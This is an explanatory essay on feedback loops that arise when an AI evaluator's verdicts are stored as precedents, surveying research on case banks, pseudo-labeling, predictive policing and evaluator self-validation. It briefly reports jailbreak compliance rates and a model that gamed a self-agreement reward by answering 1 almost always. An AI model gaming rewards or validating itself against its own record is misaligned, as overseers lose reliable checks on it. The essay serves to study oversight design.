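# Feedback loops when an AI evaluator's verdicts become its own precedents

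## How a precedent case bank works and where the loop closes

An AI evaluator is a language model that judges what another AI system has written or done and returns a verdict, such as a score, a preference between two answers, or a yes or no. Developers turned to such evaluators because human judging is slow and costly. The verdicts now also shape the systems being judged. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists reward signals for reinforcement learning and the curation of synthetic training data among their uses. An evaluator can decide each case from its instructions alone, or it can also consult a case bank, a searchable store of past cases, each with its facts and a recorded verdict. If the evaluator's new verdicts are added to the bank, its earlier decisions, including mistaken ones, guide its later ones.

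Someone can check the stored answer to a mathematics problem, but an ethical question has no agreed answer key. A "mistake" on an ethical question therefore has to mean a verdict that is wrong by some chosen standard, such as the majority view of a panel the operator trusts to judge it.

### Why an evaluator gets cases as well as principles

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model applies them when it judges outputs. But a word like "fairness" gives a model little guidance by itself. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing AI models with judges, imagines two models facing the same new problem. One applies principles of justice and fairness in whatever sense its training data gave those words. The other looks for the pattern in a set of decided cases and extends it. Caputo concedes that the second model also relies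 on its own understanding of fairness, but the people who chose the cases should be better able to predict what it will do. He borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's picture of a rule with a clear core and a vague fringe, which decisions in particular disputes gradually clarify.

Some experimental support comes from a related task, refusing harmful requests. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, prompted three open models with either a long code of safety rules or a short code plus illustrative cases. All three complied with harmful requests less often when given the short code and cases, but the difference was sometimes small. Under one automated jailbreak attack, the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied 78% of the time with the long code and 72% with the short code and cases. It complied only 44% of the time with no safety reasoning in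 the prompt, so both kinds of prompt made it less safe under this attack. Training the same model on case-based reasoning, rather than prompting it, lowered the figure to 30%. People mostly agree on the right answer to harmful requests, so these results are weaker evidence about questions on which people disagree.

### One judgment, step by step

In an invented example, an evaluator judges whether an assistant should help a parent read a teenager's private messages. A mother writes that her fifteen-year-old son has become withdrawn, she has seen a stranger's number on his phone, and she wants to get into his messaging app.

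The procedure starts with a description of the case, such as the boy's age, the reason for the worry, and whether she has tried talking to him. The search can use only what this description includes. Software converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compares it with the embedding of every stored case. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is (a · b) / (|a| |b|) and gets closer to 1 as their directions become more similar. The few nearest cases become the precedents for this judgment. Because the search uses textual similarity as a proxy for moral relevance, a story about a mother and a stranger's number may rank above one about a father and a daughter, even if only the latter involves the consideration that matters here.

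Each precedent comes with its facts and a label, which is the verdict stored with the case. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider an entry complete when it contains both the case and a judgment of which kinds of AI response to it are appropriate. A bank can also record each case's provenance, meaning who or what decided it, which precedents were in view, and which model and version of the bank were used.

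The evaluator reads the mother's case beside the labeled precedents and gives its verdict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that, on close calls about refunds, warranties and claims, such labels shifted three models' decisions toward the labeled outcomes. The verdict then becomes a training signal. If the assistant's draft offered to unlock the app and the evaluator decides it should not have, the draft gets a low reward, and training makes similar answers less likely.

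Judging the mother's case does not change the bank. The loop closes if the operator then chooses to store her case with the evaluator's verdict as its label. The next day a father asks something similar, and her case comes up among his precedents. Unless the operator marks it as AI-labeled, the evaluator cannot tell it from a seed case, one whose verdict people set before the bank began to grow. Her case keeps guiding new verdicts until somebody overrules it by declaring it wrong and removing its authority.

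Banks that grow this way still seem uncommon. You et al. found that most evaluators with a memory keep only short notes within a single run, and that few carry reusable experience from one case to another. *CyberJurors* (2026), which simulates juries for e-commerce disputes, is a partial example. A model that can see older guidelines writes one for each new case and adds it to the base, but the verdict records come from a benchmark's training set.

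### The step that an automatic loop leaves out

Storing solved cases for reuse is much older than language models. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s, solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, set out the cycle that became the field's standard description: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution, and retain whatever is likely to help with later problems.

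The "revise" step tests the solution. Someone applies it in the real world, or a teacher evaluates it, and it is repaired if it fails. Aamodt and Plaza note that this usually takes place outside the case-based system and that results can be slow; a medical treatment may take from a few hours to several months to show whether it worked. The system may store the case in the meantime, but must mark it as unevaluated. A simulation can sometimes do the testing. CHEF, an early recipe-planning program, ran each plan through an internal model of cooking and used the failures it found to repair the plan.

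The loop in the example retrieves, reuses and retains cases as this cycle does, but it has no revision step unless the operator builds one. (That is an inference from the cycle; Aamodt and Plaza were not writing about AI evaluators.) Revision is also unusually hard to add for ethical judgments. When a drug doesn't work, the patient stays ill, which shows the failure, but no later event shows that the assistant should have refused the mother. If she reads the messages and finds that her son was in danger, reading them turned out to be useful, but that doesn't establish whether it was justified by what she knew when she asked. For such an evaluator, revision has to mean that a person, or perhaps another model, reviews the verdict.

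### Two proposals in which people set the labels

Two University of Washington projects brought case banks into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In both projects, people gave the verdicts.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether past decisions guide new ones better than written rules do. The first task was to keep or remove a Reddit comment, and each stored comment was labeled with its actual moderation outcome. The second was to rate the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5, and each label was the average rating from people with a particular history of seeing or receiving toxic posts. A tenth of the sampled cases formed the precedent bank, which stayed fixed throughout, and another tenth served as test cases.

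For each test case, the system retrieved the fifteen nearest precedents and showed them, with their labels, one at a time to a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model only marked whether each precedent was relevant to the new case. The verdict was the most common label among the precedents marked relevant, with the nearest one breaking any tie. Chen and Zhang call this binding precedent. In a parallel version, human participants selected the relevant precedents. The comparison groups, human and machine, worked from the community's published rules or from rating guidelines.

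| Group whose decisions served as the standard | Gain over written rules, people selecting (points) | Gain over written rules, model selecting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had seen them and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

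These gains are large, but the samples are small. The human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. Accuracy here also means agreement with the group's earlier decisions, which is a sensible standard for a community's own norms but a more debatable one for ethics. The exception, r/AmItheAsshole, gives some reason to doubt that the result carries over to ethics, since people there argue about who behaved badly in a personal conflict. The task was still to moderate comments, though, not to settle the conflicts. Chen and Zhang suspect that the forum's lenient moderation left less ambiguity for precedents to resolve.

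After choosing their precedents, the human participants also made a decision that was not bound by the vote. These decisions were significantly better than decisions made from written rules in only one of the five groups, r/AmItheAsshole, where the gain was 20 points. Chen and Zhang did not run this variant with a model because they could not fit all the precedents into one prompt. Their experiment therefore did not test an evaluator that reads labeled precedents and then makes its own decision, as in the mother's case. The version where the vote is binding treats stored verdicts as reliable, which is reasonable when moderators made them. But if AI verdicts entered the bank, each wrong one would count as a full vote whenever the model found it relevant.

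Chen and Zhang could draw on years of recorded decisions, but Feng and colleagues studied how to proceed when no such record exists, with legal advice from AI systems as their test domain. They gathered 33 seed questions, many from a Reddit forum for legal problems, and in August 2023 held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practicing lawyers. The experts considered five styles of response, ranging from a content warning or a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and discussed which would be appropriate and what would change their minds. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold user data, and the facts that mattered included whether minors played the games and whether the advertisers also collected data.

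GPT-4 then wrote variations of the seed questions along those lines. In one version, advertisers collected nothing, and in another, they shared everything with the company. In the last stage, crowd workers rate how appropriate and how harmful each style of response would be, and fix variations that make no sense. It matters that people make the judgments, even though GPT-4 wrote some of the facts.

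Feng and colleagues proposed and illustrated this process but did not test whether a model judges better with the finished repository. In a 2024 essay, Caputo, who later began working with the team, noted that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model. Feng and colleagues expected the repository to grow, since some new questions would have no close precedent, and they wanted experts and the public to keep supplying the judgments.

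### Thirty days of growth

The invented evaluator's bank starts with 200 seed cases about parents and teenagers' messages, and the operator adds 50 of the evaluator's own verdicts a day. On day 4, the bank has as many AI-labeled cases as seed cases. After 30 days, 1,500 of its 1,700 cases, or 88%, are AI-labeled. If the search returns five precedents at a time regardless of their source, on average more than four will by then be the evaluator's own verdicts.

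That alone is not a problem, since 1,500 sound verdicts would make a better bank than 200. Three things can go wrong, and a bank can have one of these problems without the others.

Error compounding occurs when stored errors cause further errors, raising the share of wrong cases in the bank above what the evaluator's unaided error rate would produce. Suppose the seed cases are all correct by the panel's standard, and the evaluator, working without precedents, gets one case in ten wrong. Thirty days of storage would then add 150 wrong cases, about 9% of the bank, without any compounding. If the count were instead 240 because early mistakes misled later judgments, the extra 90 would be due to compounding. Good precedents could also reduce the count below 150.

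Drift is a gradual change in verdicts on the same kind of case that nobody decided to make. In the first week, the evaluator approves helping the mother, whose fifteen-year-old son may be in contact with a stranger. A week later, with her case in view, it approves helping a father who knows of no stranger but finds his daughter secretive. By the end of the month, it approves helping parents who are merely curious about their seventeen-year-old. Each verdict is close to the one before it, and none need look like an error. An operator could detect drift by giving the evaluator the same test case every week, but this would not show whether the verdicts were getting worse.

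Lock-in is the state in which early verdicts keep leading to more of the same verdict and ordinary new cases no longer change the pattern. For example, the evaluator might approve a run of requests in its first days in which the parent pays for the phone. By day 30, it retrieves five of those approvals for any request that mentions who pays the bill, approves the request, and adds that verdict to the bank. A parent might now describe something that would have led the evaluator to refuse on day 1, such as a plan to share the messages with relatives, and still get approval. The locked-in verdict can be correct, in which case the bank is merely stable, but ordinary new cases can no longer correct it if it is wrong.

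### The slower loop through training

The evaluator's verdicts can also influence later verdicts without going through the bank, because the developer uses them to train the assistant. If that assistant, or a model descended from it, later becomes the next evaluator, the old verdicts will have shaped its dispositions. This loop takes as long as training and deploying a model, while the bank's loop can close as soon as the next similar case arrives.

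The remedies also differ. Suppose that after 30 days the operator distrusts the bank, deletes the 1,500 AI-labeled cases and starts again from the original 200. If the new evaluator learned from those 1,500 verdicts, it may still approve the curious parents of the seventeen-year-old even though the bank now holds only the seed cases, and the operator will not be able to find the reason in the bank's records.

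## The case for letting the bank grow from its own verdicts

Deleting the 1,500 AI-labeled cases would also remove some precedents on questions that none of the 200 seed cases cover. The evaluator would have to answer those questions again without a close precedent. The argument for letting a bank grow starts from this loss.

### Situations the seed cases do not cover

Suppose a new app lets teenagers talk to an AI companion, and parents begin asking for help to read the transcripts. All the seed cases concern messages between people. The closest ones may depend on the danger posed by a stranger or the privacy of the friend at the other end, and a chatbot raises neither issue in the same way. The evaluator will have poor guidance for the first such request whether or not the bank can grow. If the operator stores that verdict, later requests will have a close precedent, which they would lack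 if the bank stayed fixed.

People could decide the new cases instead, as Feng and colleagues intended, but their time is limited. If seven panelists each spent ten minutes on all 50 of a day's cases, they would need more than 58 hours between them. *CyberJurors* reports that e-commerce platforms ask 17 volunteers to vote on each dispute, and that recruiting them typically takes several days.

Keeping AI verdicts out of the bank doesn't prevent the evaluator's mistakes, either. The evaluator still judges 50 cases a day, and its verdicts still train the assistant. Storing the verdicts leaves a record, so a reviewer who finds one bad approval can search for others like it. But an ordinary log would also allow that search, so this is a better reason to keep records than to use them as precedents.

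The coverage argument is stronger, but it assumes that close precedents help much more than distant ones. In *DA-RAC*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that reads an instruction and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Their method first shows the judge the five precedents nearest to the new case, each with the answer that people preferred. They compared this with showing the same precedents for every case and with showing none.

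| What the judge saw | Accuracy, GPT-4o mini (%) | Accuracy, GPT-5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest precedents, chosen for each case | 91.3 | 84.7 |
| Fixed set, chosen for variety | 64.7 | 80.7 |
| Fixed set, chosen as most typical | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| Fixed set, chosen at random | 52.0 | 76.0 |
| No precedents | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| No precedents, but a written rubric and step-by-step reasoning | 74.7 | 64.0 |

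The test of GPT-4o mini had only 50 examples, all with a correct label of 0, which weakens its apparently strong support for close precedents and its evidence that irrelevant ones are worse than none. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a judge that always answered 0 would score 100%. Their description of the dataset implies that the precedents were also labeled 0, so the judge may have done well partly by repeating that label. Simple copying can't explain the whole pattern, because the random precedents would also have been labeled 0, and accuracy with them was close to chance. But the judge might copy more readily when a precedent resembles the new case, and the experiment can't distinguish that from better judgment without test cases whose correct label is 1.

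GPT-5.1 did slightly better with random precedents than with none, which also weakens the claim that irrelevant precedents do harm. It did 4 points better with the nearest precedents than with the varied set, but that difference was not statistically significant.

All the precedents in this experiment had human labels, so at most it shows that an operator should want more human-labeled cases close to the new ones. The operator with the AI companion requests has to choose between a close case that the evaluator labeled and a distant one that people labeled, and Wu and colleagues did not compare the two. They recommend sending cases far from any known example to human reviewers.

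### Deciding like cases alike

Two parents who describe the same situation should get the same verdict, both for fairness and because an assistant learns little in training if the same answer gets a high reward one day and a low one the next. Evaluators can be inconsistent on close questions, since language models usually generate their words partly at random. If an evaluator approves a borderline request 60% of the time, two identical requests get different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Always following the first stored verdict would reduce that probability to zero.

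Consistency of this kind does not reduce the expected number of mistakes. Suppose approval is correct by the panel's standard. Without precedents, the evaluator gets about 40% of these requests wrong. If it always follows its first verdict, it has a 60% chance of getting them all right and a 40% chance of getting them all wrong. If they are all wrong, the bank contains no correct verdict on the same facts, so a reviewer is less likely to notice the mistake.

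Yin and Leake (2026), in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, suggest that storing and retrieving a model's own responses could make its later responses more consistent, even if nobody tells it which were right. They did not test this, and instead measured accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. Their case base began empty and grew from each model's own answers, which were marked right or wrong against an answer key. When an answer was wrong, the model also wrote an explanation of the error to store with the case.

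The gains were uneven. Microsoft's phi-4 rose from 78.8% to 90.9% in mathematics, but GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66.9% to 64.3% in science. Only four of the 18 combinations of model and subject showed a statistically significant difference. Yin and Leake used an answer key to show the models which stored answers to rely on, but an ethical evaluator has no such key.

### Systems that learn from their own record

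Some AI agents have improved without an answer key by learning from their stored experience. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) started agents with an empty memory and gave them a series of website tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct result. The system then writes short lessons, such as a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid, and stores them in the memory. When a similar task arrives, it adds those lessons to the agent's instructions.

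On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, this memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding lessons from apparent failures to those from apparent successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

The model that judged success was right only 72.7% of the time on those shopping tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different quality by flipping a share of the correct labels. Success rates were similar for judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest for a perfect judge. This is encouraging for growing a bank from imperfect verdicts.

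An ethical case bank may not tolerate errors as well. The simulated judges made their mistakes at random, so a bad lesson would often have good ones beside it. An evaluator that wrongly approves one merely curious parent will probably approve the next one for the same reason, so neighboring cases will share the error. The web agent also gets some correction from the website, while an evaluator that follows a bad moral verdict gets nothing comparable. If the agent follows a lesson that relies on a menu that doesn't exist, it can see that the menu is missing and try something else.

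In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) rely more directly on outside feedback. Their research agent stores each case as a situation, an action and a reward from the task environment. They report that this growing case bank added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks that differed from those the system had learned from.

*Memento* can also learn which cases are worth retrieving. In its formal model, the best policy retrieves case c in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, c)/α), where Q is the reward the agent can expect, now and later, from using the case, and α sets how much variety the search allows. A case that leads to poor results is therefore retrieved less often, even though it stays in the bank. Zhou and colleagues note that most agent memories lack such selection and keep adding cases until the burden of searching them outweighs their usefulness.

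A bank of ethical cases could copy this only if it had a source of reward. If the operator used the evaluator's own approval as the reward, cases would gain influence when they led to verdicts the evaluator already favored.

Growing memories are rarer among AI judges, and there is less evidence about them. You et al. describe a factual auditor that collects cases where a model did badly and uses them to revise its test scenarios. Another judge, which critiques answers about tables, adds new error types to a set of templates after a successful critique. Both memories guide where a judge looks for errors, which is safer than guiding what it concludes. You et al. also cite an early system whose memory brought limited benefit and may have spread errors.

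*CyberJurors* comes closer to a bank of precedents, because each guideline it stores can shape later ones. A model draws each guideline from the reasons that 17 human jurors gave for their votes. According to the paper, this "closed-loop" construction lets the collection of guidelines evolve by itself, with more consistent standards and close alignment with human ideas of fairness.

The experiments do not test those claims. None compares an early base with a later one, or guidelines written with reference to older ones against guidelines written independently. Adding precedents to the simulated jury raised its agreement with real juries' verdicts from 70.18% to 72.52%, but it matched their vote counts slightly less well. Every dispute in the base also has a human jury's verdict, which should keep the guidelines from moving far from human judgment, but a bank that grows from the evaluator's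 own verdicts lacks that protection.

### Building norms one decision at a time

Legal theory offers a more general reason to let a bank grow. If separate decisions can build up a complete set of norms, nobody has to write one in advance. *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Canavotto and Horty, 2022) makes this idea precise with a formal model of precedent in common law, the law that courts develop through their decisions.

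In this model, a case consists of factors that favor one side or the other, an outcome, and the reason for the outcome. Each decision gives its reason priority over the factors present on the losing side. Suppose an evaluator approves the mother's request because a stranger may be in contact with her son (s), although he is fifteen (f) and she hasn't talked to him first (t). The bank now ranks {s} above {f, t}, and above {f} and {t} separately.

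A new verdict is permissible if it keeps the rankings consistent. The evaluator may not refuse the next parent who mentions a stranger merely because the child is fifteen, since that would rank {f} above {s}. If that parent also has a history of violence toward the child (v), the evaluator may refuse for that reason, which adds a ranking of {v} above {s} and leaves the old one intact. Many decision makers can extend the norms case by case in this way without rewriting earlier decisions. WWTF, a research funder in Vienna, describes a project co-led by Horty that aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions in a similar way.

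The model assumes that someone has already identified the factors and knows which side each one favors, but a language model reading a parent's story has to work that out for itself. A larger difficulty is that the original model checks only for consistency. If an early verdict treats paying the phone bill as a strong reason for approval, hundreds of later verdicts can follow it without any contradiction. The early decisions therefore need to come from someone with the authority to set norms, and opponents of growth dispute that an AI evaluator has that authority.

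### Whether bad verdicts attract more challenges

Two papers from 1977 proposed how precedents could improve over time even if judges weren't especially wise. In *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?*, the economist Paul Rubin considered parties who expect to face the same kind of dispute again, such as insurance companies. A wasteful rule keeps costing them money, so they have reason to return to court until a judge changes it. Once an efficient rule is in place, they gain less from another lawsuit and tend to settle, so the rule survives.

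George Priest, a legal scholar, made a related argument in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules*, but his version doesn't require the parties to care about future cases. Wasteful rules raise the amount at stake in a dispute, and higher stakes make a trial more likely, so courts reconsider wasteful rules more often than efficient ones. Even if judges ignore efficiency, they will overturn wasteful rules at a higher rate.

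A simplified calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows how much depends on that difference. Each year, a fraction b of the bad rules and a fraction g of the good rules come before a court. Whatever the old rule was, the court leaves a good one in place with probability q. The mix settles when as many rules turn good as turn bad, which gives

good rules / bad rules = bq / (g(1 − q)).

If judges are right only half the time (q = 0.5) but bad rules come up three times as often as good ones, the ratio is 3 to 1 and 75% of the rules end up good. If good and bad rules come up equally often, only 50% end up good, which matches the judges' success rate.

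Nothing in an automatic bank makes b larger than g. A stored verdict comes up again when somebody sends a similar request, and there is no reason to expect wrong verdicts to come up more often than right ones. In an append-only bank, judging a similar request again doesn't overturn the old verdict, because the bank keeps both. The evaluator also reads the old verdict before it decides, so it may be less likely to get the answer right when that verdict was wrong.

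People could supply the missing challenges if the operator gave them a way to complain, but the evaluator's verdicts go into training, so parents never see them and know only how the assistant later behaves. The complaints would also come mostly from one side. A parent who gets a refusal can object, while a teenager whose parent reads his messages with the assistant's help may never find out. Rubin recognized a similar problem in the courts, where a rule tends to move in one side's favor if only that side has a lasting interest in it, whether or not the rule is efficient. A bank that changed only when parents complained would become more permissive, even if its refusals had been right.

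## The case for keeping AI verdicts out of the bank

An operator who can't count on complaints to correct stored mistakes may decide to use only people's verdicts as precedents. One argument for this policy is that an AI verdict adds no evidence about what people judge to be right. Another is that an AI verdict, even from an evaluator that never made a mistake, lacks the authority a precedent in an ethical case bank should carry.

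### A prediction stored as a decision

The evaluator computes its verdict from its weights, its principles, the precedents it retrieves and the facts of the new case. Call all of these together E. If v is the evaluator's verdict and h is the verdict the panel would give, then

P(h | E, v) = P(h | E).

Anyone who had the evidence E and could draw every conclusion from it would learn nothing more about the panel's view from the verdict v. Randomness in how the model generates its answer adds no information about that view, because it has no connection with the panel. Storing the mother's case adds the facts she described, but no observation of what people think the assistant should have done.

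A panelist's verdict adds information because it is a sample of the panel's view, which is the standard here, even though she also works from principles, earlier cases and her own outlook. The evaluator's verdict is a prediction of that view. It does harm when the mother's case appears among the next day's precedents in the same format as the seed cases, because the prediction then looks like a sample.

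*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the same fault in AI agents that use a second model as an "expert" tool. The second model outputs a guess that a task is high-risk, and the software records the guess as if it had come from a database. Romanchuk and Bondar propose sorting tools by type and accepting observations from sensors and database queries but not from language models.

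Their position paper has no experiments, and it assumes that the quality of an argument never counts as grounds for a belief. That assumption is too strict for ethics. Caputo points out that a judge's reasons inform whoever later uses her case as precedent. An evaluator's stored reasons might likewise raise a consideration that a later run would have missed. The argument from evidence is therefore stronger against stored labels than against stored reasoning.

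### Classifiers that train on their own guesses

Machine learning researchers encountered this problem in pseudo-labeling, where a classifier labels new examples with its own predictions and then trains on them. When the predictions are wrong, the classifier learns its own errors, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) study this effect, which they call confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*.

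They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With only 500 human-labeled photographs, plain pseudo-labeling got 52.44% of the validation images wrong. Each training batch of 100 contained about one human label. Guaranteeing at least 16 per batch lowered the error to 35.08%. Mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images and their labels, lowered it to 32.10% on its own. Using both lowered it to 13.68%. With 4,000 human labels, the error of plain pseudo-labeling was 11.40%.

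Self-made labels can also be very useful once something limits the bias. In the final comparison, which added further safeguards, a classifier trained with them misclassified 8.80% of test images, while one trained with mixup on only the 500 human-labeled photographs misclassified 37.60%. The extra, unlabeled photographs helped, probably because pictures that look alike usually belong to the same class. Similarity is a less reliable guide in ethical cases, where a history of violence can reverse the right verdict on a parent's request while changing only a few words of it.

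More recent work has language models train on the answer they give most often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in these labels. A small sample may miss the model's usual answer, and the usual answer may itself be wrong. Taking more samples reduces only the first kind of error. If the evaluator gives the correct verdict 40% of the time on requests from merely curious parents, a single run is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five runs about 68%, and a majority of 25 runs about 85%. An operator who polled the evaluator repeatedly before storing a verdict would get verdicts on these requests that were more stable but more often wrong.

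Training can make this much worse. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote came to answer 1 to nearly every problem. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists newer safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. It concludes that these safeguards reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

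The best evidence on the other side comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026). Training adds up adjustments from many problems, so a wrong label does little damage unless other wrong labels push the model the same way. The researchers compared the direction of the combined adjustment with the direction correct labels would give, on a scale where 1 means identical. The figure stayed at 1, within the margin of error, when they flipped about 20% of the labels at random, but fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length.

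The errors in majority votes behaved like the random flips. After 20 training steps on its own votes, a model's majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard problems that it had previously got wrong and had not trained on. So a model's own labels can bring out knowledge it already had but wasn't using. Correct labels still worked better. They raised majority accuracy on a 500-problem test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while the model's own votes raised it to 77.2%.

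These were short runs on mathematics, and Wilson and colleagues expect the benefit to disappear where the same errors recur across problems, as with common misconceptions. A case bank is prone to this problem because the evaluator tends to make the same mistakes on neighboring cases.

### The predictive-policing urn

Police forces have used software that predicts where crime will occur and then learns from the crimes officers find there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two neighborhoods. Each day a ball is drawn at random, and the only officer goes to the neighborhood of that color. The ball goes back in, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in with it.

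If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, chance determines the long-run share of patrols each one gets. That share follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls, and starting with one ball of each color makes every split equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the neighborhood with the 11% rate eventually gets all the patrols.

The correction is to discard finds from a neighborhood in proportion to how often the officer goes there. Suppose a share p of patrols goes to neighborhood A, with crime rate a, and the rest go to B, with crime rate b. New balls for A then arrive at the rate p × a × (1 − p), and for B at (1 − p) × b × p, so their ratio is a to b whatever p is. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, one area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. The ordinary urn eventually sent it every patrol, while the corrected urn settled near the right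 share.

Suppose an evaluator copied the verdict of one precedent picked at random and stored the result. This is an extreme case, since a real evaluator also considers the facts. The bank would work like the urn when officers find a crime on every visit. Starting from three approvals and two refusals, the long-run share of approvals would be random, with an average of 60%, whatever the panel thought. The correction would not help, because approvals and refusals would both enter at the rate p(1 − p), and the bank would approach an even split regardless of the panel's views. The correction works for policing because it removes the bias in where officers look, and officers who visit a neighborhood see whether there is crime. An evaluator that copies a verdict observes nothing about the new case, so the correction has no observations to recover.

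The urn model also shows that independent evidence can weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues added crimes that residents report regardless of where the officer is. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, their formula gives the neighborhood with less crime 46.4% of patrols when reported crimes and crimes officers discover have equal weight, close to its proper share of 47.6%. This assumes that residents report accurately, and in the Oakland simulation the reports reduced the error but did not remove it. The equivalent for a case bank is a steady supply of verdicts from people who decide without seeing the evaluator's answer.

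### Testing an evaluator against its own record

Stored verdicts can also make it harder for the operator to notice a problem. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz (2026) makes this argument about search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Researchers check an AI judge against human assessors and find good agreement. Developers then build similar judges into their systems, for example to reorder search results, and people often do prefer the results. But a high score from the judge then partly reflects the use of a similar judge to produce those results. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 from one search method and then finding that the method scores perfectly.

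An operator could make the same mistake with a case bank. Suppose the evaluator agrees with people on 80% of the 200 seed cases and would repeat all 1,500 of its own verdicts. It would score almost 98% when tested against the whole bank.

Dietz adds that developers can also build most safeguards, such as panels of several models or varied prompts, into the system being evaluated, which makes them useless as an independent check. She therefore wants fresh human judgments in every round of evaluation. Her short position paper is about document relevance, but the problem should be at least as serious in ethics, where the operator can test verdicts only against human judgment.

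### Authority as well as accuracy

Suppose the evaluator refuses to help the parents who are merely curious about their seventeen-year-old, and the panel would have refused too. The verdict is correct by the operator's standard, but another parent could still ask why it should govern her case. The operator could answer that the panel had decided it if it were a seed case, but for an AI-labeled case can say only that a model predicted what the panel would decide.

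This matters more in ethics than in mathematics. If people knew the moral truth, that knowledge might justify imposing a rule on those who never agreed to it. Without that knowledge, the rule needs another justification, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes the democratic proposal to provide one by giving everyone affected a say. Accuracy alone can't provide that justification. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a system that classifies benefit claims correctly while the claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule.

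A model also cannot answer for its decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts language models with judges and officials, whom others can hold morally responsible for misapplying a principle. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems could shape the law that governs them, and so write their own law without the authority to do it. An evaluator whose verdicts enter the bank does this on a small scale, because it writes precedents that it later applies.

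But human endorsement doesn't make a verdict right. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, notes that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms. It adds that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever the annotation budget happened to reach. Seven panelists chosen by a company have only a weak claim to speak for every family that uses its assistant. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for much more, namely rules that public forums adopt, publish with reasons and can amend.

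A panel with real authority might also delegate some of it by reviewing a sample of the evaluator's refusals and voting to let all refusals of that kind stand as precedents. The panel would then have endorsed those precedents, at least indirectly, but each unreviewed refusal would still be only a prediction. Delegation can therefore answer the argument from authority but not the argument from evidence.

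### What exclusion costs

A frozen bank leaves gaps, such as the AI companion transcripts, and it also becomes outdated, because people's views can change while its verdicts stay the same. If most families came to regard location sharing as normal, seed cases that treat it as a serious intrusion would mislead the evaluator. The evaluator's own verdicts are a poor way to update the bank, because they derive from those same seed cases and from weights fixed in training.

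New human verdicts would help with both problems. If seven panelists each spent ten minutes per case, they could judge two cases a day in 2 hours and 20 minutes of combined work, which would add 60 cases in 30 days. The operator would have to choose the cases carefully, because Feng and colleagues warn that a case makes a weak precedent if it omits key details or if people have no firm view on it.

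That leaves 1,440 of the month's cases to the evaluator, and supporters of growth can fairly ask what exclusion achieves there. The evaluator has to judge those cases unaided, and its judgment is no better than the judgment it would have stored. Exclusion makes the most difference where the evaluator gives inconsistent verdicts, because it stops one bad verdict from deciding later cases. A consistently wrong evaluator will repeat its mistake whether or not the verdict is stored, but exclusion makes the mistake easier to correct, because a better model can take over without seeing the old verdicts.

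The argument from authority is open to a harder objection. The evaluator's verdicts train the assistant whether or not they enter the bank, and 1,500 rewards and penalties may shape its treatment of parents as much as 1,500 precedents would. Anyone who rejects AI verdicts as precedents for lack of authority therefore has reason to object to training on them too. A defender of exclusion could reply that an official may have the power to decide individual claims without the power to make rules for later ones, but training turns the individual decisions into a general way of behaving.

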